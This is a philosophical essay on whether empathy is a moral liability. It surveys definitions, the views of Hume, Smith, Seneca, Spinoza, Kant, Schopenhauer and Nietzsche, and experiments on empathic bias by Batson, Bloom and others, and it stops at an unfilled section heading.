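# Is Empathy a Liability? The Ethical Arguments for and against Overriding It

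## What is meant by empathy, compassion and overriding a feeling

Empathy is the capacity to share or understand another person's thoughts and feelings. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), and philosophers and psychologists have since treated empathy as a source of kindness, moral judgment and knowledge about other minds. Most people consider it a virtue, but the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Against Empathy* (2011) that moral judgment does not depend on empathy and that empathy may even be a liability. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in a 2016 book of the same title that people who want to do good should rely on compassion and reasoning instead. Defenders of empathy answer that a person who never felt what others feel would poorly understand why hurting them is wrong and would have little motive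 to stop.

People disagree about empathy partly because they define the word differently. In 1969 the psychologist Ezra Stotland defined it as any emotional reaction to another person's emotion, which would include envy and delight at someone's misfortune. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist known for his experiments on helping, later identified eight different uses of the term in the literature, which Masterson (2020) compares with Bloom's in *Against Bloom*. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, includes both sharing and understanding in a single definition, so someone who criticizes the sharing and someone who values the understanding can argue about empathy without actually disagreeing. Batson saw no clear reason to prefer one set of labels and advised writers to choose one, state it and use it consistently. Camassa (2019) quotes and follows this advice in *"I Don't Want Your Compassion!" The Importance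 of Empathy for Morality*.

### Four responses to another person

**Emotional empathy** is feeling what one takes another person to be feeling. The empathiser can be wrong. A woman who feels nervous for her brother because she believes he is nervous is still empathising with him, even if he is calm. Karsten Stueber, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, distinguishes this state from emotional contagion, in which people catch a mood without noticing where it came from, as when panic spreads through a crowd or one newborn's crying sets off another's. Emotional empathy requires some awareness that one's feeling is a response to someone else's. Some philosophers also require that both feelings have the same object. On this stricter view, a father who is glad merely because his daughter is glad does not share her joy, because he must be glad about the thing that pleases her.

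**Cognitive empathy** is understanding what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it. It can serve good or bad ends. In *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), an episode of the podcast Social Science Bites, Bloom pointed out that it helps a kind person choose a present and a bully find the most hurtful remark. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, gives the example of a chess player or negotiator who takes an opponent's point of view in order to beat him. Some philosophers doubt that this should be called empathy, since a person can use a textbook on depression to work out that someone is sad, without any imaginative effort.

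**Compassion** is concern for another's welfare, whether or not one shares the other's feeling. Batson calls it "empathic concern" and Prinz calls it simply "concern". Some authors reserve the word for great calamities, which would exclude a paper cut, but the wider sense is necessary for the argument about empathy. Batson argues that compassion is a separate state, using the example of an unconscious accident victim. A passer-by can feel intense concern for her although she has no feelings to share. The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that the other's situation has to become partly one's own before concern arises, which makes emotional resonance central. The example shows at least that compassion does not always require a matching feeling, but it leaves open whether a person who had never resonated with anybody could develop compassion.

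An experiment by Batson and three colleagues bears on whether concern comes from seeing oneself in the sufferer. Undergraduate women read a newspaper feature about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was described as a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson interprets this as a sign that concern for strangers grows out of parental care. A simpler explanation is that the readers thought the child and the animals were more helpless. On either interpretation, similarity to the self did not drive the result, though these are self-reports about a fictional case.

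**Personal distress** is self-centred discomfort at another's suffering. Losing sight of the sufferer would relieve it just as well as her recovery would. It is easy to mistake for the other responses because it has the same trigger. Eric Stocks, a psychologist who joined the discussion of Batson's essay, reported that an unpleasant feeling caught from a victim leads observers to help mainly when they have no easier way to get rid of it. Emotional empathy can turn into personal distress when it becomes overwhelming, a change that the developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman called empathic over-arousal.

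Batson distinguishes imagining how the other person feels, which tends in experiments to produce compassion, from imagining how one would feel in the same place. Imagining oneself there can supply clues when the other's situation is unfamiliar, but it can also leave the observer absorbed in her own reactions. In ordinary life the four responses occur together. A guest at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, picture what the parents are going through, grieve for them, and also resent losing the afternoon. Bloom complains that questionnaires often fail to distinguish these responses, so readers of a finding about "empathy" need to check which one the researchers measured.

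Prinz's example of a drug addict who takes another hit and feels euphoric shows how these responses differ. An observer who shared her feeling would feel joy, while one who felt compassion would worry because the drug is ruining her. An observer using cognitive empathy would recognize her euphoria and perhaps foresee the misery to follow. Her dealer may be better at this than her family. Someone in personal distress would cross the street to relieve his own discomfort, which would not help her.

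The example depends on a narrow definition of empathy. Hoffman counted as empathy any feeling that fits the other person's situation better than one's own, including sadness at seeing a child play happily, unaware that he is seriously ill. By that standard, worry about the addict is empathy too, and Prinz does not object to using the word that way. Whichever labels are used, the example shows that copying a person's mood and caring how her life goes can conflict.

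### "Sympathy" in Hume and Smith

The modern debate descends from the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, who wrote before the word "empathy" existed. *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records that their "sympathy" covered both communicated feeling and emotional contagion. Psychologists today mostly use "sympathy" to mean compassion, so the word means something different in Hume and Smith.

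Hume describes sympathy as a mechanism in which a spectator sees the signs or causes of a passion, forms a lively idea of it, and the idea turns into the passion itself. This is close to emotional empathy. He calls compassion "pity". In *Of compassion*, a section of his *Treatise* reproduced by Hume Texts Online, he defines pity as a concern for the misery of others and derives it from sympathy. He also saw that people pity those who feel no misery. They pity an infant prince held by his enemies all the more because he does not understand his danger. Hume attributes this to the imagination, which moves from the situation to the sorrow that usually accompanies it. The spectator then feels a sorrow that he does not think the prince feels, so Hume's sympathy is wider than the definition Prinz draws from him.

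Smith went further, arguing in "Of Sympathy", the opening chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (Standard Ebooks edition), that sympathy arises less from seeing a passion than from the situation that provokes it. His example is a man who has lost his reason and "laughs and sings perhaps", unaware of his condition. Onlookers still feel anguish because each imagines being reduced to that state while somehow still able to judge it. The example resembles the addict's case, which came some 250 years later. Bloom says he opposes sympathy in Smith's sense, but Masterson objects that Smith never separated feeling from understanding as Bloom does. Smith's example supports that objection.

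### What "liability" and "rational" can mean

The claim that empathy is a liability may mean that it produces mistaken judgments. Prinz and Bloom argue that it does, because it favours people who are near, attractive or similar to the observer. The claim may also mean that other people can use our empathy to manipulate us. Prinz cites research on mock juries, which gave harsher sentences when victims were visibly emotional and lighter ones when defendants were visibly sorry, although skill at showing emotion is not evidence of what happened. He infers, probably correctly, that empathy produced this effect. Bloom adds that politicians display suffering victims to stir up hatred of whoever they hold responsible. Finally, the claim may mean that empathy harms the person who feels it, as when other people's misery exhausts nurses and counsellors.

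These charges need separate evidence, because a nurse may burn out while judging every case correctly, and a juror may be fooled without suffering for it. Bloom cites work by Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz that links poor health to excessive concern with others and to putting their needs before one's own. That trait has more to do with self-neglect than with sharing feelings, so the finding is weak evidence that emotional empathy itself harms the person who feels it. The marketing professor Gad Saad has popularised the phrase "suicidal empathy", which conflates several of the charges.

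"Rational" is just as ambiguous. In one sense, a rational person efficiently pursues whatever she wants. Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, another section of the *Treatise*. He argued that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work, so it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. In the other sense, a rational person responds to good reasons, including reasons to want some things and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* opens with a similar division between what an agent has reason to do and what coheres with her other attitudes. An act can be rational in one sense but not the other because, as Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental*, taking the means to an end may be wicked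 or crazy.

Whether a rational agent would set empathy aside therefore depends on what "rational" means. If rationality is efficiency, the answer depends on the agent's goals. Excellent cognitive empathy without emotional empathy suits a con man's goals, but a woman who wants to comfort her sister may do so best by sharing her grief. If rationality is responsiveness to reasons, the critic needs a further premise, usually **impartiality**, the view that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Defenders of **partiality** hold that a relation to someone, such as being her parent or friend, can justify giving her interests extra weight. They may accept everything the critic reports about empathy's effects and still deny that it has led anyone to judge or act wrongly.

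### Overriding, regulating and eliminating

Suppose a surgeon has one operating slot next week. The hospital ranks patients by medical need and time waited, and the man in her office is fourth. He is frightened and begs her to move him up. She feels his fear, but she knows the three people ahead of him only as entries in a file.

A surgeon overrides her empathy for a pleading patient if she still feels it but leaves him fourth on the waiting list. She regulates it if she changes its strength or direction, for example by reading the other three files and picturing those patients waiting, or by asking a colleague to take the conversation. She tries to eliminate it if she works to become a surgeon who is unmoved by pleading. Overriding protects the ranking but doesn't relieve her distress. Regulation may help with both, though picturing every patient on the list may distress her more. Elimination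 would spare her the most distress, but she would also lose information, since a patient's terror may be the first sign that his pain has changed.

That last possibility shows why overriding a feeling is not always rational. If his plea reveals that he has got worse, the hospital's own criteria require moving him up. A fair test is whether she would re-rank a patient she had never met after reading the same fact in his file. If she would not, she is responding to her feeling rather than to the change in his condition.

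Hume argued that reason never defeats emotion, because only a contrary impulse can oppose an impulse. He thought that what people call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions, such as a settled benevolence, over violent ones. On his account, the surgeon who holds firm keeps to the list because of something she cares about, perhaps fairness or the three people in the file. Philosophers who think that reason can move people by itself reject the argument, but it raises a useful question for anyone who recommends overriding empathy: which motive should take over?

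Critics of empathy differ on how far to curb it. Bloom compares the pull we feel toward close and adorable people to a racial bias that a decent person notices and overrides. He also advises people to regulate their empathy by shutting it down a little when they make moral choices, but he would not eliminate it, because it enriches parenthood, fiction and sport. Prinz calls the "extirpation of empathy" the best hope for an impartial point of view, though he leaves empathy a place in friendship. Masterson's complaint that Bloom wants to suppress empathy fits some of these proposals better than others.

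### The main positions

Bloom opposes emotional empathy as a moral guide and wants more compassion, directed by reasoning. Prinz also opposes relying on empathy. He thinks better of compassion but does not make it the foundation of morality, and he favors outrage at injustice, guilt and the pleasure of helping. Batson defends compassion as a source of unselfish motives but does not claim that shared feeling alone produces them. Michael Slote, the philosopher who has tied morality most closely to empathy, holds that moral approval consists in empathy with the person who acts. Camassa agrees with Prinz that people can make moral judgments without empathy but thinks they need it to become moral. Masterson thinks people should train their empathy to overcome its faults. Care ethicists, who start from relationships of dependence and response to need rather than impartial principles, question whether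 attention to the person at hand is a fault.

Bloom and Prinz thus criticize shared feeling, but neither asks anyone to care less about other people. Thinkers who distrusted the sorrow in compassion itself are easier to find in antiquity, especially among the Stoics, who classed pity as a disorder of the mind.

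## Pity and reason in earlier philosophy

Philosophers were still debating the Stoics' objections to pity in the eighteenth century, when Adam Smith devised a case that is a good test of each side's view. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, written within a decade of the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Smith supposes that an earthquake swallows China and asks how a humane European would take the news. The man would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps work out the effects on European trade, and then go back to his business or his pleasure. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly despite the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* notes that Smith rules out any personal tie to China, so any sympathy the man feels must come from the news alone.

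Smith then asks whether this man would let the hundred million die to keep his finger. He answers that the world has never produced a villain capable of considering it. People feel almost nothing for the distant dead but would refuse the trade, so something besides the strength of their feeling must explain the refusal. Philosophers before and after Smith disagreed about what that is.

### Seneca and Spinoza

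Seneca, a Roman Stoic, addressed his essay on mercy to the young emperor Nero, whom he had tutored. Seneca, in *Of Clemency*, recommends mercy, by which he means a tendency towards mildness in punishing, and rejects pity, which he calls a disorder of the mind caused by the sight of other people's miseries. His argument runs as follows:

1. Pity is a kind of sorrow.
2. Sorrow disturbs the mind, and a disturbed mind is bad at surveying a situation, finding expedients, avoiding danger and weighing what is fair.
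3. Nothing disturbs a wise man's mind.
4. Therefore a wise man does not feel pity.

Seneca thinks people also help each other for reasons other than pity, so this doctrine need not be cold. His wise man calmly does everything that pitying people do. He reaches out to the shipwrecked sailor, takes in the exile, restores children to their mothers, frees the gladiator and buries the criminal's corpse. Seneca thinks he also does it better, because he gives as if he were sharing out common property, while people who want to look tender-hearted fling their alms at the poor and shrink from touching them. The pity that Seneca attacks is close to personal distress, since he attributes it to weak minds that cannot bear to watch suffering.

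The third premise is part of the Stoic definition of wisdom, so non-Stoics need not accept it. The second is an empirical claim. It is plausible for overwhelming grief, but less so for moderate sadness, which many nurses and parents feel while still acting competently. Seneca also seems to contradict himself. He complains that people who feel pity consider a man's misfortunes and ignore their cause, as when women moved by tears would let the worst criminals out of prison. But a few lines later he defines pity as sadness at evils that one believes are undeserved. Someone who believes this has already considered the cause, even if she is wrong about it.

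Seneca's own example of mercy begins with a feeling. When the prefect Burrus pressed Nero to sign the execution of two brigands, Nero exclaimed that he wished he had never learned to write. Seneca hoped that this "untutored impulse" would mature into settled decision. (It did not. Nero later had his mother murdered and ordered Seneca to kill himself.)

The Stoic wise man would not grieve over the earthquake. He would send help if he could, because he believes he was born to be useful to everyone, and he would consider his finger a small matter in a large world. This describes an ideal person well enough, but Smith's European does not meet that ideal.

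Baruch Spinoza, writing in the seventeenth century, distinguished more explicitly between ideal and ordinary people. In part 4 of his *Ethics*, he argues that pity is a pain, which is bad in itself because it lowers a person's power to act. Pity does good by making us try to free the sufferer from misery. But someone who lives by reason wants this anyway, since he desires for others the good he seeks for himself. Pity therefore adds only pain for him, and Spinoza concludes that it is "in itself bad and useless". He adds that people easily moved by sorrow often do things they regret, partly because false tears deceive them.

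Spinoza limits the conclusion to people who live under the guidance of reason, and says that a man moved to help by neither reason nor pity is rightly called inhuman. He denies that humility and repentance are virtues, but grants that they do more good than harm because few people live by reason. He does not say the same of pity, though the same reasoning seems to apply. On this view, the snoring European would be better off with reason than with pity, but taking away what pity he has would make him worse.

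Spinoza's argument also works only if reason motivates people to help as dependably as pity does. He has an elaborate theory of why it does. A reader who rejects that theory can agree that pity is painful and sometimes misleads people, and still think most people would help less without it.

### Kant on suffering together

Immanuel Kant admired a Stoic saying about friendship. The wise man wants a friend so that he can stand by him in poverty, sickness or prison, but when he finds that he cannot rescue him, he asks "what is it to me?" Vilhauer, in *Sages, Sympathy, and Suffering in Kant's Theory of Friendship*, quotes the argument that Kant attached to this saying in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797):

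1. When my friend suffers and I cannot help him, the trouble itself affects only him.
2. If I let his pain infect me through my imagination, two people suffer instead of one.
3. Nobody can have a duty to increase the ills in the world.
4. Therefore nobody can have a duty to do good from compassion.

Kant's premises concern a friend whom I cannot help, but his conclusion concerns doing good in general. If my pain leads me to relieve my friend's, total suffering may fall. Kant also assumes that sharing my friend's pain does nothing for him. Smith had argued earlier in his book that grieving people find relief in a listener who sympathises. If so, the listener's sorrow reduces the sufferer's, and total suffering could rise or fall.

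Kant's arithmetic works best in a case like China, where millions of Europeans could make themselves miserable over people who would never know. Smith, who usually defends sympathy, agrees with Kant here. He mocks the "whining and melancholy moralists" who think that nobody should be happy while others are in misery. For every person in pain, he says without giving a source, there are twenty in prosperity or tolerable circumstances, and he sees no reason to weep with the one rather than rejoice with the twenty. He also thinks that people mostly fake such sorrow, and that even if they could feel it, it would do nothing for those beyond our reach, whom he compares to the inhabitants of the moon. Like Kant's argument, this one loses its force when the observer can help.

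Kant had argued in the *Groundwork* (1785) that sympathy is an unreliable guide. It is amiable and deserves encouragement, but it stands "on the same footing with other inclinations". A person who helps because he feels like helping does the right thing only when his feelings happen to favour it. In Kant's view, an act has moral worth only when the agent does it because it is right, so help given from sympathy alone has none. He gives the example of a philanthropist whose grief has extinguished his sympathy for others but who still helps them from duty, and whose help therefore has moral worth. In a case by the philosopher Barbara Herman, which Vilhauer cites, a sympathetic onlooker helps a struggling man move a heavy load, and the man is a thief with his loot. The example counts against sympathy only if the onlooker would have carried on after finding out, because a conscientious helper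 who didn't know the goods were stolen might have made the same mistake.

But in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also says that sympathetic feeling is generally a duty, and that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion. He advises us to seek out the places where poor people lack necessities, and not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons in order to spare ourselves painful feelings. He thinks nature gave us these feelings to accomplish what the thought of duty alone might not. He reconciles this with the doubling argument by limiting the duty to one of two kinds of sympathy, a free capacity guided by practical reason. The other kind is a passive susceptibility that spreads between people like warmth or an infectious disease.

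Scholars disagree about how much this concedes. Fahmy describes the usual reading, on which sympathetic feelings matter because they help us fulfil other duties, and argues that it underestimates the duty. Marcia Baron thinks Kant's wise man switches off his sympathy when it can do no good, while Lara Denis thinks he only keeps it from overwhelming him. Vilhauer sides with Denis and goes further, arguing that I cannot adopt a friend's aims as my own, including her aim of being free from pain, without sympathising with her, so even a sage must suffer with a friend he cannot help. Hildebrand, in *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy*, denies that fulfilling one's duty requires sympathetic feeling at all. The advice about sickrooms fits the usual reading best, because Kant recommends the visits for the help they lead to. Vilhauer's conclusion depends on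 his account of what adopting an aim involves.

For Kant, respect for the moral law forbids the European to sacrifice other people's lives to save his finger, whatever he feels. Kant would not require him to lose sleep over their deaths. His remedy for weak feeling is to go and see the suffering, which works for a debtors' prison across town but would have been little use to a European hearing about an earthquake in China.

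### Schopenhauer and Nietzsche

Arthur Schopenhauer thought that Kant had the matter backwards. He submitted *On the Basis of Morality* to a prize competition of the Royal Danish Society of Sciences, which refused him the prize in 1840 although nobody else had entered. He argues by elimination:

1. Every deliberate action aims in the end at someone's well-being or suffering.
2. An action that aims in the end at the agent's own well-being is egoistic and has no moral worth.
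3. An action that aims at another person's suffering is malicious and has none either.
4. So an action has moral worth only if concern for another person's well-being or suffering directly moves the agent to help or spare him.
5. This happens only through compassion, in which another's suffering moves me as my own ordinarily does.
6. Therefore only compassion gives an action moral worth.

His word for compassion, *Mitleid*, literally means "suffering with", and he thinks the compassionate person shares the other person's pain. But she feels it as theirs, not her own, which distinguishes compassion from personal distress.

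Schopenhauer supports the argument with a story. Caius and Titus are both in love, and each has a rival he could murder without being caught, but both decide against it. Caius explains that his maxim could not have served as a universal law or, in a version aimed at Smith, that spectators would not have sympathised with the deed. Titus says that when he began the preparations, he saw for the first time what was going to happen to the man and felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer asks which of them is the better man. Most readers will choose Titus, because they would be alarmed by a man who needs a theory of ethics to keep him from murder.

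The story is weaker support for the claim that *only* compassion counts. A Kantian can reject the first premise, because someone may return a lost wallet simply because it belongs to its owner, without thinking about anyone's well-being. Titus could also picture his victim, which Smith's European cannot do. Schopenhauer knew that compassion does not arise on every occasion, but he replied that it does not have to. Someone who has once understood the suffering that injustice causes adopts a principle of harming nobody, and can draw on it when the feeling is absent. This explains well why the European would refuse the trade. He has felt for people he knows, formed a principle, and now applies it to strangers. But he is then acting on the principle, so compassion is at most the origin of his motive.

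Friedrich Nietzsche admired Schopenhauer in his youth and later attacked him on this point. In *Daybreak* (1881) he argues that pity is itself a form of suffering, so whoever pities adds to the suffering in the world. He says that anyone who deliberately looked for occasions to pity, and kept all the misery around him in mind, would become ill and melancholy. Kant had made a similar argument about pity for people we cannot help. Nietzsche applies it to pity in general, and dismisses the relief that pity sometimes brings as occasional and insignificant. He offers no evidence that pity relieves less suffering than it adds, and a moment of pity that gets a starving child fed removes far more suffering than it causes.

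Nietzsche also argues that pity demeans its object. In *The Gay Science* (1882) he says that what a misfortune means to someone depends on the whole course of her life, which an onlooker hardly knows. But the onlooker treats the misfortune as a plain evil, to be removed as quickly as possible, and so treats her as a simpler and weaker person than she is. Kant had already called help from pity insulting, because it expresses the goodwill one has toward someone unworthy. Prinz likewise describes pity as having a "downward direction", unlike admiration, which is directed upward.

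Anyone who has received this kind of pity will recognise the complaint, but it applies to condescension, and a person who grieves alongside a friend does not look down on her by doing so. If the fault lies in not knowing what the misfortune means to her, the remedy is to ask her, which calls for more cognitive empathy. The charge also fits the earthquake badly, because a rescuer does not interrupt the inner development of people trapped under a collapsed house. Neither of Nietzsche's charges gives the European a reason to refuse the trade, though Nietzsche did not intend them to.

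### Hume's general point of view

David Hume held that moral approval comes from sympathy, but he admitted that we sympathise more with people who are near us or resemble us. If approval varied with sympathy, we would think less of an honest man in China than of an equally honest man in England, and Hume observed that we do not.

Hume's solution in book 3 of the *Treatise* is that we correct for our position when we judge a person's character. We set aside our own interests and approve or disapprove through sympathy with the people his character regularly affects, such as his family, friends and colleagues. Anyone can take this general point of view, so people with different relationships to him can reach the same verdict. In Hume's example, a master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from Roman history. He does not conclude that the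 servant is more admirable, because he knows that Brutus would have affected him more strongly had he known him as closely. Hume compares this to seeing a beautiful face from twenty paces, which pleases us less than it would up close but which we do not call less beautiful.

Prinz calls this "bad psychology". He argues that people rarely take up such a point of view, and that empathy is probably the main thing that stops them. We can feel for outsiders only when someone makes their similarity to us vivid, and nobody can do this for every person in need. He adds that people who relied on empathy would condemn a good friend's insensitive spouse more readily than the leader of a murderous regime abroad, and that this does happen.

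Prinz's own example suggests a way to test the objection. A woman may spend an entire dinner complaining about her friend's husband and never mention the dictator, but if asked which man is worse, she will surely name the dictator. Distance affects her anger but not her judgment, as Hume described. Prinz cites no study showing that people fail to correct for distance in this way. The brain-imaging work he cites found weaker responses to the pain of people from other ethnic groups, but it measured empathy, not considered judgments of character.

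Hume says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language when the sentiments are harder to change. His general point of view requires sympathy with the people around the person being judged, which is a much smaller task than feeling for everyone in need. Hume designed it to explain how people agree about character. It would be a poor way to make them care equally about everyone, because Prinz is right that nobody could feel for everyone in need.

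Hume thinks that moral approval is a feeling, which raises a difficulty that Prinz could press harder than he does. If the woman at dinner has corrected only her language, it is unclear what feeling her verdict on the dictator expresses. Hume could say that she feels a calm disapproval, too faint to notice beside her irritation with the husband. He could also say that she is reporting how she would feel if she lived under the dictator. But then her judgment depends on working out what she would feel, and reasoning plays a larger part in it than Hume's theory usually allows.

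Hume's general point of view explains why we would all condemn a man who made the trade to save his finger, but it explains less about what restrains the man himself. Given his remark about the scratched finger, Hume could not appeal to reason alone. He would have to rely on the man's humanity or concern for what others think of him.

### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith thought benevolence, which he calls a "feeble spark", was much too weak to hold back self-love. He says that "reason, principle, conscience" restrain us instead. Like Hume, he compares this to how we correct for distance when we look at things. From his desk, an immense landscape of woods and mountains seems only big enough to cover the small window. To compare the mountains with the room, he has to imagine himself about equally far from both. Likewise, to compare his finger with the lives of strangers, he has to look at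 both as a third person with no particular connection to either side would. This impartial spectator sees that Smith is one person among a multitude, no better than the rest, and that a man who sacrificed the others to himself would deserve their resentment.

Smith's spectator differs from Hume's general point of view because he watches the agent's own choice and so gives the agent a motive. Smith compares this motive with what makes a tolerably good soldier risk his life, knowing that his companions would scorn him if he shrank from danger. He says the motive is often not love of mankind but love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters. Schopenhauer would object that such a man spares the Chinese in order to think well of himself. But the man would deserve contempt for letting them die only if their lives mattered, so although self-respect moves him, their lives are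 the reason it should.

The conscience Smith describes involves a great deal of imagination and concern for others' reactions, which complicates any attempt to use him to defend reason against feeling. Masterson draws on Smith to argue that empathy is indispensable in forming the conscience, so suppressing empathy might damage the conscience that is meant to correct it.

Smith did not want our feelings to be impartial either. He thought the Stoics were nearly right about our own pain and poverty, which we should bear almost as calmly as a neighbour would, but wrong about the people we love. A man who felt no more at the death of his own son than at that of another man's would be a bad father, and on such matters Smith recommended novelists and playwrights such as Richardson and Racine over Zeno and Epictetus. He asks us to stop overrating ourselves, but he lets us grieve more for some people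 than for others, unlike Seneca, whose wise man achieves fairness by grieving for no one.

The spectator is strictest about harm. He forbids a poor man to steal from a rich one, even when the poor man would gain far more than the rich man would lose. But he also approves of people who give up their own greatest interests for the still greater interests of others. If the European could save China by losing his finger, he ought to give it up, though he would probably still sleep worse the night before losing it than the night after an earthquake he could do nothing about.

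## The argument that empathy is biased

Smith's European cares more about his own finger than about a hundred million strangers, and Bloom and Prinz object to a similar unevenness in how people feel about one another. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it makes people care more about those it falls on and leaves them blind to everyone else. *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* (Peterson, 2017) recounts two of Bloom's examples from American news. In 1987, a one-year-old known as Baby Jessica fell into a well, and strangers gave her family large sums unrelated to the rescue. In 2005, Natalee Holloway disappeared on a trip to Aruba, and the media covered her case more than the genocide then under way in Darfur.

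Prinz adds everyday cases. Teachers may give more time to the students they identify with than to those who need them most. Adults may favour sweet children and neglect "bratty teens". A moving appeal for hunger relief may lead donors to help one family rather than a village. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People feel more emotional empathy for those who are near, similar to them or appealing.
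2. Nearness, similarity and appeal should not decide who gets help.
3. People cannot correct this bias while they go on relying on empathy.
4. Therefore empathy should not guide moral decisions.

*In defense of empathy* (Passos-Ferreira, 2015) gives a shorter reconstruction of Prinz's argument: empathy biases moral judgment, and anything that biases moral judgment should be avoided. The longer version is stronger because it gives a reason to discard empathy rather than repair it.

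The second premise is most plausible for choices among strangers, since few people object when a mother comforts her own child first. Slote thinks empathy determines our obligations even to strangers. He holds that killing someone face to face shows a greater lack of empathy than bombing them from the air, so the obligation not to do it is stronger. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, tests this with two cases. A soldier guns down an Afghan family to relieve his frustration, and a drone operator in Miami kills another for the same reason. Kauppinen says that if the victim were his own son, he would object just as strongly to either method of killing. Most parents would agree, and if so, the distance between killer and victim does not affect how wrong the killing is.

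### The waiting list

Prinz's best evidence comes from an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Before participants heard an interview with a terminally ill child called Sheri Summers, the researchers asked some to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. Participants could then move her up a waiting list for a drug that would make the rest of her life more comfortable but not save her. The researchers warned them that this would push back children who had waited longer or were sicker. (The child and the drug company were fictitious, and Prinz describes the list as a queue for organ transplants.) Seventy-three percent of those who imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those who stayed objective.

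Peterson defends empathy but agrees that moving her up was unfair. Of the five studies he reviews, he thinks only this one provides significant evidence that a prompt to empathise can lead people to act immorally. He also points out that the researchers did not measure emotional empathy. They asked participants how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt, and these feelings are closer to the concern that Prinz prefers. The experiment is therefore evidence against compassion at least as much as against shared feeling.

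In a companion experiment in the same paper, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks. Those who had been led to feel for one worker tended to favour her, but they agreed with the other participants that favouring her was less fair and less moral. This fits Bloom's advice to override empathy, because these participants already knew which choice was fair. It gives less support to Prinz's claim that empathy misleads people about what is right, because feeling for the worker did not change their view of what was right.

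Prinz also argues that empathy is a weak motive, citing findings that it leads people to help only when they have to give up little. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reply that a feeling too weak to motivate anyone could not cause the favouritism he complains of. Prinz could respond that empathy may mainly make people generous when others bear the loss. Participants lost nothing by moving Sheri up the waiting list, but the other children on it had to wait longer. Other experiments by Batson count against this response, since participants who felt for a fellow student volunteered to take electric shocks in her place. Prinz answers that guilt and the hope of feeling good may also have motivated them.

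The two experiments support each other, but the same team ran both, and Peterson notes that the waiting-list sample was a fairly small group of American undergraduates. It is also unclear what the instructions did. Across many experiments with such instructions, telling people to stay objective has lowered their concern, but telling them to imagine another person's feelings has not reliably raised it above what they felt with no instructions. If the same holds here, the 73 percent may be close to how people ordinarily behave when they hear a sick child speak. Favouritism would then be common in ordinary decisions, but a short instruction to stay objective would have removed more than half of it.

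### Pain in other ethnic groups

Prinz cites brain imaging to support the claim about similarity. In 2009 Xu and colleagues showed white and Chinese participants videos of people being touched on the cheek with a needle or a cotton bud. The needle videos activated brain regions that earlier researchers had linked to empathy for pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex. The activation was stronger when the person in the video belonged to the participant's own ethnic group.

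Peterson thinks this probably reflects a real bias in unconscious processing, but he notes two limits. The strength of the brain response did not correlate with how empathic participants said they were, and the researchers did not ask anyone to help or judge anybody.

Other laboratories have since found similar differences with other methods. In 2010 Alessio Avenanti and colleagues showed black and white participants in Italy a needle entering a hand, and measured how their motor systems reacted. The participants reacted to hands of their own group and to a hand coloured violet, but hardly at all to hands of the other group. The violet hand looked less like their own than the other group's hands did, so visual similarity cannot explain the result. Learned attitudes to particular groups are a better explanation. In a 2015 study of Chinese students who had moved to Australia, Yuan Cao and colleagues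 found that those with more everyday contact with people of other races responded more strongly to those people's pain. This was a correlation, and students who already felt more for white Australians may have sought their company.

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. People who felt more for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. Those who felt more for their own group tended to be less willing to help the other group and more willing to see it harmed. A person could therefore narrow the gap in empathy by feeling more for outsiders or less for their own group. Defenders of empathy recommend the first, while Prinz would have people feel less empathy for both groups.

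### Empathy and punishment

Bloom also argues that empathy makes people cruel, because someone who feels a victim's pain wants to hurt whoever caused it. He and Nicholas Stagnaro told people about atrocities such as the kidnapping of journalists in the Middle East and asked them to choose a response, from doing nothing to a ground invasion. More empathic people favoured harsher responses.

Persson and Savulescu reply that empathy amplifies this anger but does not cause it. People, like many other animals, retaliate against anyone who harms them or those close to them, and feeling for the victim makes the retaliation fiercer. Feeling for the offender as well would restrain it. They conclude that people should spread their empathy more evenly, so that someone judging a crime also considers how things look to the accused.

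In an experiment published in 2014, Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin told 162 participants about a student who was competing with a stranger for a small cash prize, and let them decide how much painfully hot sauce the stranger would have to eat. Some participants who felt for the student gave the stranger more. The stranger had done nothing wrong, so retaliation does not explain the result. These participants may have been trying to help the student win, which would make this another case of helping someone at a third party's expense. The result is fragile, however, because the effect depended on which variants of two hormone-receptor genes the participants carried, and findings about single gene variants have a poor record of replication.

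It also isn't clear that less empathy makes people more lenient. *When empathy leads to aggression* (Camara and colleagues, 2025) found that people with more callous and unemotional traits cared less about victims but were more inclined towards harsh punishment, so a judge cannot rely on being cold to avoid vindictiveness.

### Choosing whether to feel

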